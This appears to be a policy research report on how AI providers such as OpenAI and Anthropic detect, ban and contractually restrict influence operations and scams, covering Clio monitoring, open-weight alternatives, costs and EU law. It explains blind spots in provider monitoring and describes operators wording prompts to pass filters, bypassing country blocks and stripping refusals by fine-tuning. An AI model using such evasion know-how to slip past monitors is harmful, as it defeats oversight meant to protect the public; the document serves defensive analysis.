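Human review would help, but not enough. Spending 15 minutes on each flagged user would take about 250,000 hours, or more than 120 years of full-time work for one person. If reviewers judged 99% of the users correctly, they would ban about 9,800 operators and 10,000 innocent people, so about half of the bans would still be wrong.

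The provider can do better if it looks for a second sign, such as several accounts sending requests built from one template, before it sends anyone to a reviewer. Suppose 90% of operators and only 0.1% of other users show this sign.

| Stage | Operators remaining | Innocent users remaining | Share who are operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 9,900 | 999,990 | 1% |
| Second sign | 8,910 | 1,000 | 90% |
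| Human reviewer | 8,821 | 10 | 99.9% |

The provider now bans only ten innocent people, but it misses nearly 1,200 operators. The real results would be worse, because the calculation assumes the two signs are unrelated among innocent users. For example, an honest campaign consultancy might both write a lot of political posts and use templates, so it would be much more likely than other users to reach the final stage.

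Heavy users are also more likely to be wrongly flagged if the classifier scores each message separately. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages at random, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

A tip makes the search easier because investigators can start with a much smaller group. If a warning like the one about Kenya let a provider narrow its search to 1,000 accounts, ten of which belonged to operators, the same classifier would flag about ten operators and one innocent user.

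In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that much of the activity it investigates falls into a "gray zone", where a request could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Its examples were translating a text, modifying code and creating a website. When a Stop News user asked ChatGPT to translate a Russian video script into French, the request probably looked like ordinary translation work. It became part of an influence operation because of where the video appeared and who was behind it, neither of which the user had to mention.

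OpenAI focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". It monitors activity with both automated systems and human reviewers, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*.

### Clio: looking for patterns across users

Anthropic has published details of one tool it uses to find such patterns. Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, sorts large numbers of conversations into groups so that analysts can see what people use Claude for without reading the conversations.

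Claude first notes features of each conversation, such as its topic, language and length. The system then groups similar conversations, and Claude gives each group a title and summary that should leave out private details. It arranges the groups into broader categories that analysts can browse. The system drops groups below a minimum size, and Claude checks the summaries again for anything that could identify someone.

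In September 2024, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that produced spam to influence search results. None of the individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts used similar prompts. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* reported that the spammers had worded their prompts carefully, apparently to get past the normal filters. LKM Company also made requests that resembled one another and wrote articles to improve search rankings. However, Anthropic does not mention Clio when it explains how it found LKM or the other eight influence operations.

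Clio's privacy protections are weaker when Anthropic uses it for enforcement. Researchers need only the summaries, but investigators must identify the accounts behind a suspicious group before Anthropic can ban them. Anthropic lets a limited number of safety staff do this. In 2024 it wrote that it did not act automatically on Clio's results.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an outside test of the research version. Specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify people from summaries that Anthropic planned to publish. They could not identify any users, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. This is good evidence that the published summaries protect users, but the test did not cover Anthropic's internal use of the tool, so it is not evidence that investigators handle private conversations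 properly.

Anthropic also warned researchers that the summaries sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems, partly because Claude's instructions encourage it to describe harmful behaviour clearly. An alarming summary is therefore a reason to look at the accounts, but not enough on its own to ban them.

The minimum group size protects individuals, but it may also hide small operations. In the research version, a group must include several users, and LKM had only one account. Its conversations might have been grouped with those of honest marketing firms, where they would have been hard to notice. Anthropic may set different limits for its enforcement staff.

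### How long the operations ran

Threat reports rarely give the dates on which an operation began and ended. Other dates in the reports provide rough limits for some cases.

| Operation | Earliest known date | When the provider banned it | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKM Company | June–July 2025, when the operators created most of the fake X accounts | December 2025–August 2026 | 4 to 15 months |
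| Russian state media, Moldovan user | Before the election on 28 September 2025 | December 2025–August 2026 | At least 2 months |
| Malaysia Pulse | 10 May 2026, when someone registered the domain | By the end of August 2026 | Less than 4 months |
| Trolling Stone's Facebook Pages | 14 October 2025 | By the end of February 2026 | Less than 5 months |
| International Burke Institute | February 2025, when someone registered the website | By 25 August 2026 | Up to 19 months |
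| Bogus Bylines | July 2025, the date of its first known article | By 8 October 2026 | Up to 15 months |

These estimates cover the operations' public activity, which may have started before or after the operators began using the provider's model. The Burke Institute's website may have existed for a year before anyone used ChatGPT to promote it, so OpenAI did not necessarily miss the accounts involved for 19 months. The Malaysian platform was probably older than its news site, which was one part of it.

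Anthropic wrote that it can often "disrupt an operation before it gets off the ground" because it sees the material while operators are still preparing it. Its own cases offer limited support for this claim. LKM had already published almost 9,000 articles. The former Sputnik Moldova editor had spread false claims about President Maia Sandu before the election, and Anthropic did not ban the editor until at least two months after the vote. The Bangladeshi operator had scheduled videos on YouTube months in advance, so some could have appeared after the ban unless YouTube removed them.

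The published cases probably make detection look slower than it usually is. An operation that runs for a year gives a provider more material for a case study than one banned on the first day. Investigators may also leave an account open for a while to find out who else is involved.

### What providers can't see

Some business customers have agreements that the provider will not store their prompts or the model's answers. The provider can still run automatic checks when a request arrives, but investigators can't go back through months of requests, which they may need to do to recognise a pattern.

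The *Clio* paper (2024) and Anthropic's 2026 research pilot both left API and other business customers out of their published results. Anthropic may still monitor these customers, since it found the Bangladeshi operator's program, which used the API. But outsiders know much less about how people use Claude through business accounts.

Intermediaries can also hide who wrote a request. Anthropic has used Clio to catch people trying to resell access to Claude without permission. One reseller's account may carry requests from many unrelated people, which makes any one person's pattern harder to pick out. Stolen API keys can cause a similar problem. In a 2026 hacking case, Anthropic found that an intruder using stolen keys had mixed their own requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners.

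Running Claude through separate software doesn't always hide an operator's purpose. The operator Anthropic linked to the United Arab Emirates used a private platform with an AI persona called "Deadshot". In hundreds of sessions, the platform gave Claude the same file, which described a plan "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally" and named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic would have had much less evidence if the operator had kept that information out of the prompts.

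### Privacy, politics and mistaken bans

Providers can't investigate influence operations without looking closely at how people discuss politics. In the months before the 2024 American election, Anthropic used Clio to find groups of conversations about US politics and voting. Most of those users were presumably ordinary voters. Analysts would normally have seen only summaries, but even that level of monitoring may make some people less willing to ask a chatbot about politics.

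Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so a dissident there who wants to use Claude has to hide their location, just as the state propagandists did. If the dissident also writes political posts in several languages under a false name, the account could look a lot like an influence operation.

The MEK case raises a similar problem. The movement has genuine supporters, who might ask Claude to write Persian posts with the same slogans and arguments as the posts of the users Anthropic banned. The strongest reasons for the ban were that those users had impersonated a real activist, invented news and secretly profiled people inside Iran. A classifier that learned to recognise the movement's vocabulary could also flag honest supporters.

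Anthropic's definition of an influence operation doesn't strictly require concealment, which adds to the risk that investigators who apply it loosely will ban people who openly promote an unpopular cause.

Users can appeal, but appealing is harder for someone who needs to stay anonymous. A marketing firm can show a provider its company registration and contracts. An Iranian dissident might have to reveal their name to prove that they don't work for the government, and may reasonably prefer to lose the account.

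## What a ban achieves when open-weight models are available

After a provider closes an influence operation's accounts, the operator can return to the same provider, move to another company's hosted model, run an open-weight model, or stop. An operator may combine the first three options. Stopping can mean ending the whole operation or continuing it without AI, which Russia's state broadcasters could easily do.

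### Where the known cases went

| Outcome | Known cases | What remains uncertain | How outsiders learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the same provider | Stop News, two Iranian operations, the Kenyan operator (on ChatGPT) | How long the new accounts lasted | The provider recognises the operator and says so |
| Move to another hosted model | A2Z, the Kenyan operator | Whether they already used both providers before the ban | A second provider finds them |
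| Open-weight model | CopyCop | Whether a ban caused the move | Leaks, interviews, stray text in articles |
| Stop | None confirmed | Everything | Known accounts go silent and stay silent |

The table omits the Chinese police teams because, if the user's reports were accurate, they were running local models before OpenAI banned the account. It also omits the Bangladeshi operator because Anthropic expected the operator to return but did not report that this happened.

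The table can't show which outcome is most common, because some are much easier to discover than others. To take invented figures, suppose that 100 banned operators divide equally among the four outcomes, and that the public learns of 60% of the returns, 20% of the moves to another provider, 4% of the switches to open-weight models and none of the operators who stop. The published record would then contain 15 returns, 5 moves and 1 switch. Returns would make up 71% of the known cases but only 25% of all cases.

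### What the text costs

The LKM network published at least 8,913 articles. At about 1,200 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word, and 1,200 tokens are roughly 900 English words), the total is:

$$8{,}913 \times 1{,}200 = 10{,}695{,}600 \text{ tokens}$$

DeepSeek also runs its open-weight models on its own servers for paying customers. It raised its prices steeply in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but generating the whole network's output would still have been cheap.

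| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of all the articles |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak | $0.66 | $7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, peak | $1.32 | $14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak | $3.96 | $42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $535 |

LKM probably paid Anthropic much less than $535, because Anthropic found no influence operations on its Fable models, and its other models cost less. The table also leaves out the cost of input tokens, which for rewriting an article include the original and some instructions. Even with twice as many input tokens as output tokens, all charged at the higher output price, the peak bill for V4-Flash would be only $42.

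An operator could also avoid the bill by running a small model at home. A computer that generates 50 tokens a second would need about 59 hours to write everything LKM published in several months.

### What costs more than text

Other parts of an operation cost more, but some are still cheap. LKM had at least 320 X accounts. New accounts often need a phone number that can receive a code. Researchers in Cambridge spent a year recording what sellers charge for this kind of verification, and one of them, Jon Roozenbeek, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* reported an average of ten cents for an X account.

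| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text | V4-Flash at peak prices | $14 |
| Phone verification | 320 X accounts at $0.10 | $32 |
| Web addresses | 70 at about $10 a year | $700 |
| Adapting the software to a new model | Three days of a programmer's time at $300 a day | $900 |

The last two rows are rough guesses. DeepSeek's service accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so some programs need only small changes to switch to it. But someone would have to check that a new model reliably met LKM's formatting requirements in 20 languages.

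A ban by an AI provider affects only the text and the software, so the operator keeps the web addresses and social media accounts. Platforms can impose higher costs by removing accounts, at least in some countries. The University of Cambridge reported that verifying an account costs an average of $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification, compared with $0.26 in the United States. Replacing the nearly 200 accounts that the campaign against Takaichi reportedly lost would cost almost $1,000 with Japanese phone numbers, but about $20 at the average price for X.

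The operator also has to get people's attention, and the cost of that is harder to estimate. An account with 600,000 followers takes years to build or a lot of money to buy. The Russian user in Fish Food planned a project with a budget of up to $600,000 a year, more than 40,000 times what LKM's text would cost on V4-Flash. Most of that money would have gone to people and events.

### How good the alternatives are

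Open-weight models are still somewhat behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a gap of about eight months in April, when it tested a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on its own set of tests (CAISI, 2026). In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, placed ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking based on people's preferences between answers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot planned to release the weights later that month. Anthropic had already released the stronger Fable 5, so the headline was premature, but Kimi's result suggests that the gap is small for ordinary writing.

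None of these tests measures how useful a model is for an influence operation. The evidence on what operators need is patchy:

- **Persuasion.** Open models seem to do well here. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a small Llama model extra training for persuasion, and it matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in several settings, according to Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*. Conversations full of information persuaded people most, though more persuasive models were also less accurate. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result shows that small models can persuade people, but not that they match the best closed models of late 2026.
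- **Agents.** Tests of hacking ability are a rough guide to how well a model could run an operation like the MEK's, because they also involve long tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
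- **Images.** In a test that asks models to judge furniture assembly from photographs, open models were about seven months behind. But most operators want to make pictures, not interpret them, and anyone has been able to download a capable image generator since Stable Diffusion came out in 2022.
- **Languages.** Models generally write worse in languages with less text to learn from, so a ban could hurt an operator who writes Bengali for villagers more than one who writes English. Olejnik tested only English. CopyCop has published in Swahili and Turkish since it moved to its own model, but nobody seems to have measured how good the writing was.

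A seven-month delay matters little to an operator who was satisfied with an older model. CopyCop was probably still using a 2024 version of Llama well into 2025. The delay matters more to operators who build software, such as those behind the Malaysian platform. The largest open-weight models also need far more memory than a home computer has, so a small operator would have to use a smaller model or rent a server.

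### Why bans might achieve very little

The loss to an operator from a ban has three parts. Let $t$ be the number of weeks without any model, $T$ the weeks the operation would otherwise have continued, and $C$ the cost of switching. Let $H$ and $S$ be how much the hosted model and its substitute are worth to the operator each week, compared with working without AI. The loss is then:

$$L = tH + (T - t)(H - S) + C$$

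People who think bans are nearly futile can argue that a banned operator can find another model within days, that the substitute writes almost as well, and that switching costs less than a month's wages.

$H$ may also be small. OpenAI observed in October 2025 that operators were repeatedly adding AI to their existing workflows rather than building new ones around it. Nimmo had similarly described operators as mixing AI with human writing (Michigan Public, 2024). The Chinese campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan went ahead anyway, and CopyCop's most successful stories depended little on its text generator.

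Olejnik gives the fullest technical version of this argument. He used four models that can run on ordinary hardware, including one built into Google's Chrome browser. Each model played eight political characters, such as a sarcastic far-right commenter, and replied to 180 discussions from a Reddit debate forum. In half of the 11,520 replies, the character also had to answer a counter-argument. Another local model scored how well each reply fitted its character.

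The character affected the replies more than the model did, which suggests that an operator could switch models and keep much the same voice. When the characters had to answer counter-arguments, they became more extreme. Olejnik concluded that defenders should worry less about access to models and more about finding campaigns. He thought the characters' unusual consistency might help with detection, since real people vary more from one conversation to the next.

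The study shows that small models can produce political comments cheaply and in character. It doesn't show that anyone would believe them, because no human judged the replies. The judge was a version of Qwen3-30B, one of the four models that wrote the replies, and models may score their own style higher. The experiment also left out accounts, followers and moderators, and most of the operations in threat reports failed at those points.

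A2Z is also evidence against the futility argument. Its accounts went quiet for about eleven weeks after OpenAI's ban in June 2024, even though Meta had released Llama 3 in April. The operator may have had other reasons to pause, but having a free model available does not guarantee that someone will switch to it immediately. A2Z used OpenAI's models for almost everything, so $H$ was large and adapting the software probably took some time.

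Another weakness in the argument that bans are futile is that much of the evidence shows only that AI hadn't helped the operators much. In Fish Food, for example, the text of a tweet seems to have mattered less than who posted it. If so, a ban would have little effect on the operator even if open-weight models did not exist.

### Why bans might still matter

Operators keep using hosted models although free open-weight ones exist. OpenAI blocks users in China and Russia, and Anthropic blocks users in Iran, but operators in all three countries got around the restrictions. The Iranian users verified their Claude accounts with foreign phone numbers, and the promoters of the Burke Institute reached ChatGPT through VPNs, Fortune reported. Stop News went back to ChatGPT after it was banned. These operators probably would not go to this trouble if they could easily replace the hosted models.

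Olejnik expected state operators to avoid companies' servers because the companies might discover them. The Chinese, Iranian and Russian cases show that many use those servers despite the risk.

People who run influence operations may prefer a company's chatbot to an open-weight model because it writes better or is more convenient. OpenAI found that users in the campaign against data centres had ChatGPT write code to automate their work, extract usernames and format data for worksheets. A general assistant that needs no setup is very useful for office tasks like these. There is also a market in unofficial access. Anthropic found a group that offered discounted access to Claude while secretly sending its customers' requests to another model.

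This evidence comes only from operators who chose hosted models. Users who got around a country block can probably get around a ban too. Some operators also use hosted and local models for different jobs. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that the operators OpenAI caught "typically" planned with ChatGPT and carried out the work with other models. That claim is stronger than OpenAI's own account, which gave only a few examples. In one of them, Chinese-speaking users asked about automating phishing with DeepSeek, but OpenAI could not confirm that they did it.

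Bans can at least delay operators. An eleven-week interruption could cover an entire election campaign, even if the operator later recovers completely. The timing of an interruption therefore matters as much as its length. LKM would have lost little from a week's pause in publishing its search-friendly articles, but a week without a model just before a vote could ruin an operation that had to respond to daily news. However, the published cases contain no clear example of a ban that stopped an operation at such a moment.

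The investigation behind a ban often damages an operation more than the ban does. In the Burke Institute and Kenyan cases, other companies acted on information from OpenAI. Exposure can also make journalists, editors and unwitting employees more careful. None of this would work if the operator ran the model on their own computer, because no company would have any records to share.

This gives providers a reason not to ban too quickly, although the operation can keep using any account left open. A reasonable compromise is to look for connected accounts and warn other companies first, then ban the whole group at once. Anthropic and OpenAI may already do this, but they rarely publish the order of their actions.

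A ban probably delays an operator who needs a model for simple writing by a few days, and one who has built a lot of software around a model by several weeks. That delay is worthwhile because closing an account takes the provider little effort, but it is seldom enough to end an operation. In most of the published cases, sharing the investigation's findings seems more valuable than the ban.

### Licences and safeguards

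Developers of open-weight models can't close an operator's account, but they can set conditions for using the model. DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT licence (Hanks, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pricing & API Migration*), which allows any use, including propaganda. Meta's terms for Llama forbid using it to create or promote disinformation, but CopyCop's operators apparently used it anyway. Meta would gain little by suing someone in Moscow. Licence terms might deter a firm such as LKM, which has an address in France and ordinary clients, if the developer could prove which model the firm had used.

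Before releasing a model, developers can also train it to refuse harmful requests, but this protection is weak once people have the weights. Researchers have repeatedly shown that brief further training on a small number of examples can remove most refusals, and the thousands of modified models described earlier show that many people have done this.

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data suits specialised knowledge that most users never need. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute found that models trained without texts about biological threats were much harder to retrain on that subject. The method would not suit influence operations, because they depend on abilities that journalists and campaigners also need, such as writing a news article, translating a script or arguing for a politician.

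Even an open-weight model's intact safeguards would miss much of this work, because requests like LKM's would probably get past them too. Refusals would help more against requests that state the deception, although Anthropic reported no refusals in the MEK case.

### Companies that host open-weight models

Companies that host model files for download, such as Hugging Face, could still act after a release. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from 4chan's politics board, but people who already had copies could keep and share them. Hosting companies could also remove models advertised as uncensored. That would inconvenience beginners and some legitimate researchers but do little to stop an operator who already has the files.

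Companies that run open-weight models on their servers and sell access can monitor and ban users, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. DeepSeek, for example, could ban an operator who left ChatGPT for its hosted open-weight model. The best open-weight models are too big for most home computers, so if every company that hosts them looked for influence operations and shared indicators, the operators with the fewest resources would have to use smaller models.

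Such cooperation would be hard to achieve. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so one that monitors its customers closely may lose business to one that doesn't. Some hosts promise not to store requests, which honest customers value. DeepSeek may also be reluctant to investigate operations that serve the Chinese government. No hosting company has become known for publishing regular threat reports about open-weight models.

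### OpenAI's own open-weight models

OpenAI has also released models that it cannot monitor. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss in two sizes, and the smaller one can run on a good home computer. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people modify the models and use them commercially.

Before releasing its open-weight models, OpenAI tried to find out what a malicious user could do with them. It retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either. It also compared the model with open-weight models already available, since a release adds little danger if people can download something equally capable elsewhere.

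They did not run a similar test for influence operations. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe dangers. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Those measures make sense for ChatGPT, but OpenAI can't investigate someone who runs gpt-oss on their own computer, and that person can retrain the model to ignore its rules.

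The omission may not have made much difference. Operators could already choose among Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, and none of the published influence cases involves gpt-oss. OpenAI could have supported that argument by comparing how well modified versions of gpt-oss and competing models wrote propaganda in several languages. The comparison would also have given other developers a baseline for their own releases.

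### Measuring the effect of a ban

To measure how often banned operators return, researchers would first need providers to publish when each operator first used a model, when the ban took effect and when the operator next appeared. They could then calculate what share had returned after one, three or six months. An operator who has not reappeared should count as "not seen so far", because they may return later or may already have returned unnoticed.

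One company's cases would give only a rough estimate of how often banned operations return. OpenAI has exposed about 30 influence operations. If six of them had returned within six months, the return rate would be 20%, but with so few cases the plausible range would be about 10% to 37%. Providers could get a better estimate by combining their records. They could also measure how often operators move between hosted models by checking how many of those banned by one company appear among another's users.

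Public posts would help researchers detect when a banned operation switches to an open-weight model. Researchers could save LKM's fake newspapers, as Wack and colleagues did with DCWeekly, and check whether they stopped publishing after Anthropic's ban, slowed down or continued in a different style. Anthropic did not report what happened to them. If the newspapers kept publishing, that would show the operators had found another way to write, but researchers might not be able to tell from the style alone whether they used an open model, another company's service or human writers.

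A fall in posting after a ban would not prove that the ban caused it, since platforms may have acted at about the same time, as with A2Z. Providers and platforms could separate some of these effects by recording the date of each action. A provider investigating several similar operations could also ban them on randomly chosen days within a short period, such as two weeks, and compare the posts of those already banned with those of the rest. The delay would let some operations run a little longer, so this would be acceptable only for small ones that were not threatening anybody.

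## Who is responsible for what API customers build

An AI developer can ban its own customers, but the people behind an influence operation may be customers of a business that uses the developer's API. Some of these businesses buy access through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google instead of from the developer. The developer, the cloud company and the business each see a different part of the activity.

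| Party | What it can usually see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, selling directly | Requests and answers from the customer's account, and who pays for it | The customer's account, and some kinds of answer for everybody |
| Model developer, selling through a cloud company | How much the customer uses the model, and sometimes warnings about harmful content | Some kinds of answer, and the account if the cloud company cooperates |
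| Cloud company | The customer's billing details and other cloud services | The customer's access to the model and to rented servers |
| API customer | Its users' accounts, payments and requests | A single user |
| End user | Who ordered the material and where it will appear | The operation itself |

The row on sales through a cloud company relies on older contracts. In its terms for people who used Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it received data such as the volume of use, but not the content. In undated terms for Amazon's cloud, Anthropic wrote that it was also notified when someone submitted harmful content. A few thousand articles would not stand out by volume, and a rewritten news story would rarely count as harmful. Under those terms, Anthropic would have had little chance of finding a firm like LKM in either cloud without help.

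The API customer is often best placed to stop misuse without cutting off other users. If the "Viktor" agent platform was a commercial product, its maker could have closed the MEK's workspaces and left the others open, while Anthropic might have had to cut off the whole product.

### Date Bait: banning an automated product

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, very likely in Cambodia, that were defrauding men in Indonesia through a romance scam it called "Date Bait". The scammers' aim was money rather than politics, but like A2Z, they had automated part of the deception.

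Scammers bought social media ads for "Klub Romantis", a supposed dating and escort service, and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to an AI chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram with a promo code and a tracking link. There, workers using ChatGPT and software using the API both handled the conversation. They steered him to a fake dating platform, where a "mentor" pressed him to pay for a series of tasks, ending with the largest payment, which the scammers called "the kill".

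OpenAI cut off the automated part of the scam from its model by banning the API customer. It also banned the ChatGPT accounts that the scammers used to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. OpenAI doesn't say whether the scammers continued with another model.

OpenAI could easily decide whom to ban because it treated the API customer as part of the scam. The chatbot's end users were the scam's victims, so the ban didn't take a useful service away from honest users. OpenAI also had plenty of evidence from the accounts. Some of the people using them asked ChatGPT how to connect software to OpenAI's API, and one gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

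OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers typed, and it could not verify their figures. OpenAI also seems to have converted one demand incorrectly, giving 20.5 million rupiah as $12,000 when it was worth about $1,200.

An earlier political case was less clear-cut. The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* reports that OpenAI cut off the start-up Delphi in January 2024. Delphi had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a super PAC, a group that can raise unlimited money to support a candidate. The bot came with a notice that it was an AI tool. OpenAI acted against Delphi because Delphi was its customer. The super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model.

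### What the contracts forbid

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open campaigning at scale | Forbidden | Allowed if it isn't deceptive | No general ban |
| Fake personas and hidden sponsors | Forbidden as deceit, impersonation or astroturfing | Forbidden in detail, including the sale of tools | Forbidden if meant to deceive |
| A customer's own users | The customer is responsible | The customer is responsible | The customer must ensure that they comply |
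| Location and ownership | Supported countries only | Supported countries only, and no companies controlled from elsewhere | Supported countries only |

OpenAI has the broadest political ban. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit campaigning, lobbying, election interference and efforts to discourage voting. *Political Campaigning Restrictions* still allows a campaign to use the models for internal memos, research or a speech for a person to deliver. The campaign may not use them to produce emails, posts, comments or ads at scale, even if a person reviews each one, or to run a public chatbot. OpenAI says this should give society "more time to adapt to AI".

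In September 2025, Anthropic dropped its general ban on campaign and lobbying content to focus on deception and voter targeting (Anthropic, 2025). Its *Usage Policy* now forbids people to invent personas or news outlets, hide who is sponsoring a message, or spread material through websites that only look independent. It also forbids them to "market, sell, or solicit funding for" services that do these things, which closely fits LKM and BBS. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

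OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce. An investigator who sees a customer generate 5,000 messages for a candidate doesn't need to find out whether the candidate's name will appear on them. Anthropic's rule often depends on that fact, which may be visible only after publication. But OpenAI's rule also stops a small, honest campaign from sending letters that a richer one can pay staff to write. And it might not cover LKM's articles about Congolese mining deals, because OpenAI defines campaigning as support for or opposition to a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI would then have to rely on its rules against deceit.

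Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI, revised in December 2024, is closer to Anthropic's approach. It forbids deceptive impersonation, misleading claims about democratic processes, and deceptively passing off generated material as entirely human work, but it has no general ban on campaigning.

### What customers owe for their users

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 made each customer responsible for everything that happened under the customer's account, including what people did through the customer's own app. ConductAtlas dates the current version to 1 January 2026, and an April 2026 copy for US government buyers has the same clause. The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over the customer's app. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* has similar clauses, and Google's cloud terms require customers to make reasonable efforts to prevent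 unauthorised use.

These clauses settle who pays if somebody sues, but do little to help find an operation. The duties listed in OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements don't include checking who the end users are or looking for coordinated accounts. Anthropic does require anyone who offers a public chatbot to tell people they are talking to an AI. It can also ask customers to help verify their identity and what they use the service for. That would be a sensible first step with a suspicious agency.

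OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets it ask a customer to suspend an end user's account, and lets OpenAI suspend the account itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. This works for an office whose staff have OpenAI accounts. But people who use a customer's own app usually have accounts only with the customer, so if the customer refuses to suspend one, OpenAI can only limit or suspend the customer.

OpenAI used to check developers' products in advance. In February 2021 it said it would not allow generators of tweets and Instagram posts, and developers later had to register their apps. It ended registration on 9 November 2022, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, and switched to automated and manual monitoring. Advance review suited a company with a few hundred applications to read, but it would be very slow for one with millions of developers.

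Since November 2026, OpenAI has again required approval for companies, such as resellers, whose services give other people direct access to its models. Apps that only use a model for their own features don't need approval, so a firm could start selling a dashboard for running fake accounts that pose as citizens without it. The dashboard would break OpenAI's other rules, but OpenAI could enforce them only after detecting it.

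Providers can look for such products because their contracts let them use customers' content for enforcement. OpenAI's 2025 agreement permits this, and lets the company keep abusive material after a contract ends and share information about it to protect others. Google has said it keeps prompts from its Gemini API for 55 days to detect abuse. But some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing.

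### Countries, owners and identity checks

All three companies limit where people can use their models. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) also barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, Anthropic described itself as the only frontier AI company with such a restriction. The article also described relay services that pass requests from China through accounts abroad.

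The ownership rule is mainly about espionage and competition. It would not have affected the influence firms that providers have named, since LKM is French, BBS is Turkish and STOIC is Israeli.

Identity checks could do more against some operators. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may ask for business records, a physical government ID or both before granting access to certain products or models. A person can verify only one organisation. Anthropic checks identity in only "a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It does so through a company called Persona, which may ask for an ID and a live selfie.

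A strict limit of one account per person would have been very inconvenient for the Bangladeshi operator, who would have needed 28 other people to verify the remaining accounts. LKM could have just submitted its company registration. The checks work best against someone who needs many accounts, but a provider learns very little from them about whether a real company is honest.

OpenAI's checks also leave a large gap, because people who fail them can keep using whatever they already had access to. If that includes a decent text model, an influence operation may not need anything more.

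### European law

The EU's AI Act separates those who make models from those who build and use systems. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. The Act does not require those companies to tell the developer who their users are. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

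Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks to assess. Harmful manipulation roughly means using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The code mentions limiting API access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

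This is probably the closest any AI law comes to giving developers a duty over influence operations. It requires OpenAI to consider in Europe a risk that the company had removed from its Preparedness Framework. But the duty concerns a model's risks as a whole, so a developer could meet it and still miss a particular agency with 70 fake newspapers.

An API customer doesn't become responsible for the underlying model by writing instructions for it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few marketing firms could afford that. Even the people who make uncensored versions of Llama use far less, so in practice the rule doesn't make them providers.

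However, a customer that sells a chatbot under its own name is the provider of an AI *system* and has separate duties. It must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and it must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

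Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A real newspaper can easily meet that condition. LKM's reporters were invented, so they could not take editorial responsibility, though an agency might claim that one of its managers had. A regulator would then have to find the agency, which was already the difficult part.

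The Act also classifies systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and record-keeping. It excludes tools that only help organise a campaign. These rules were also due in August 2026, but the May agreement postponed them to 2 December 2027.

For a marketing firm, the EU's regulation on political advertising, an older kind of rule, may matter more. Since 10 October 2025, it has required political ads to show who paid for them and required the firms that prepare or place them to keep records. It applies whether a person or a model wrote the ad, and it covers invoices, which AI companies never see.

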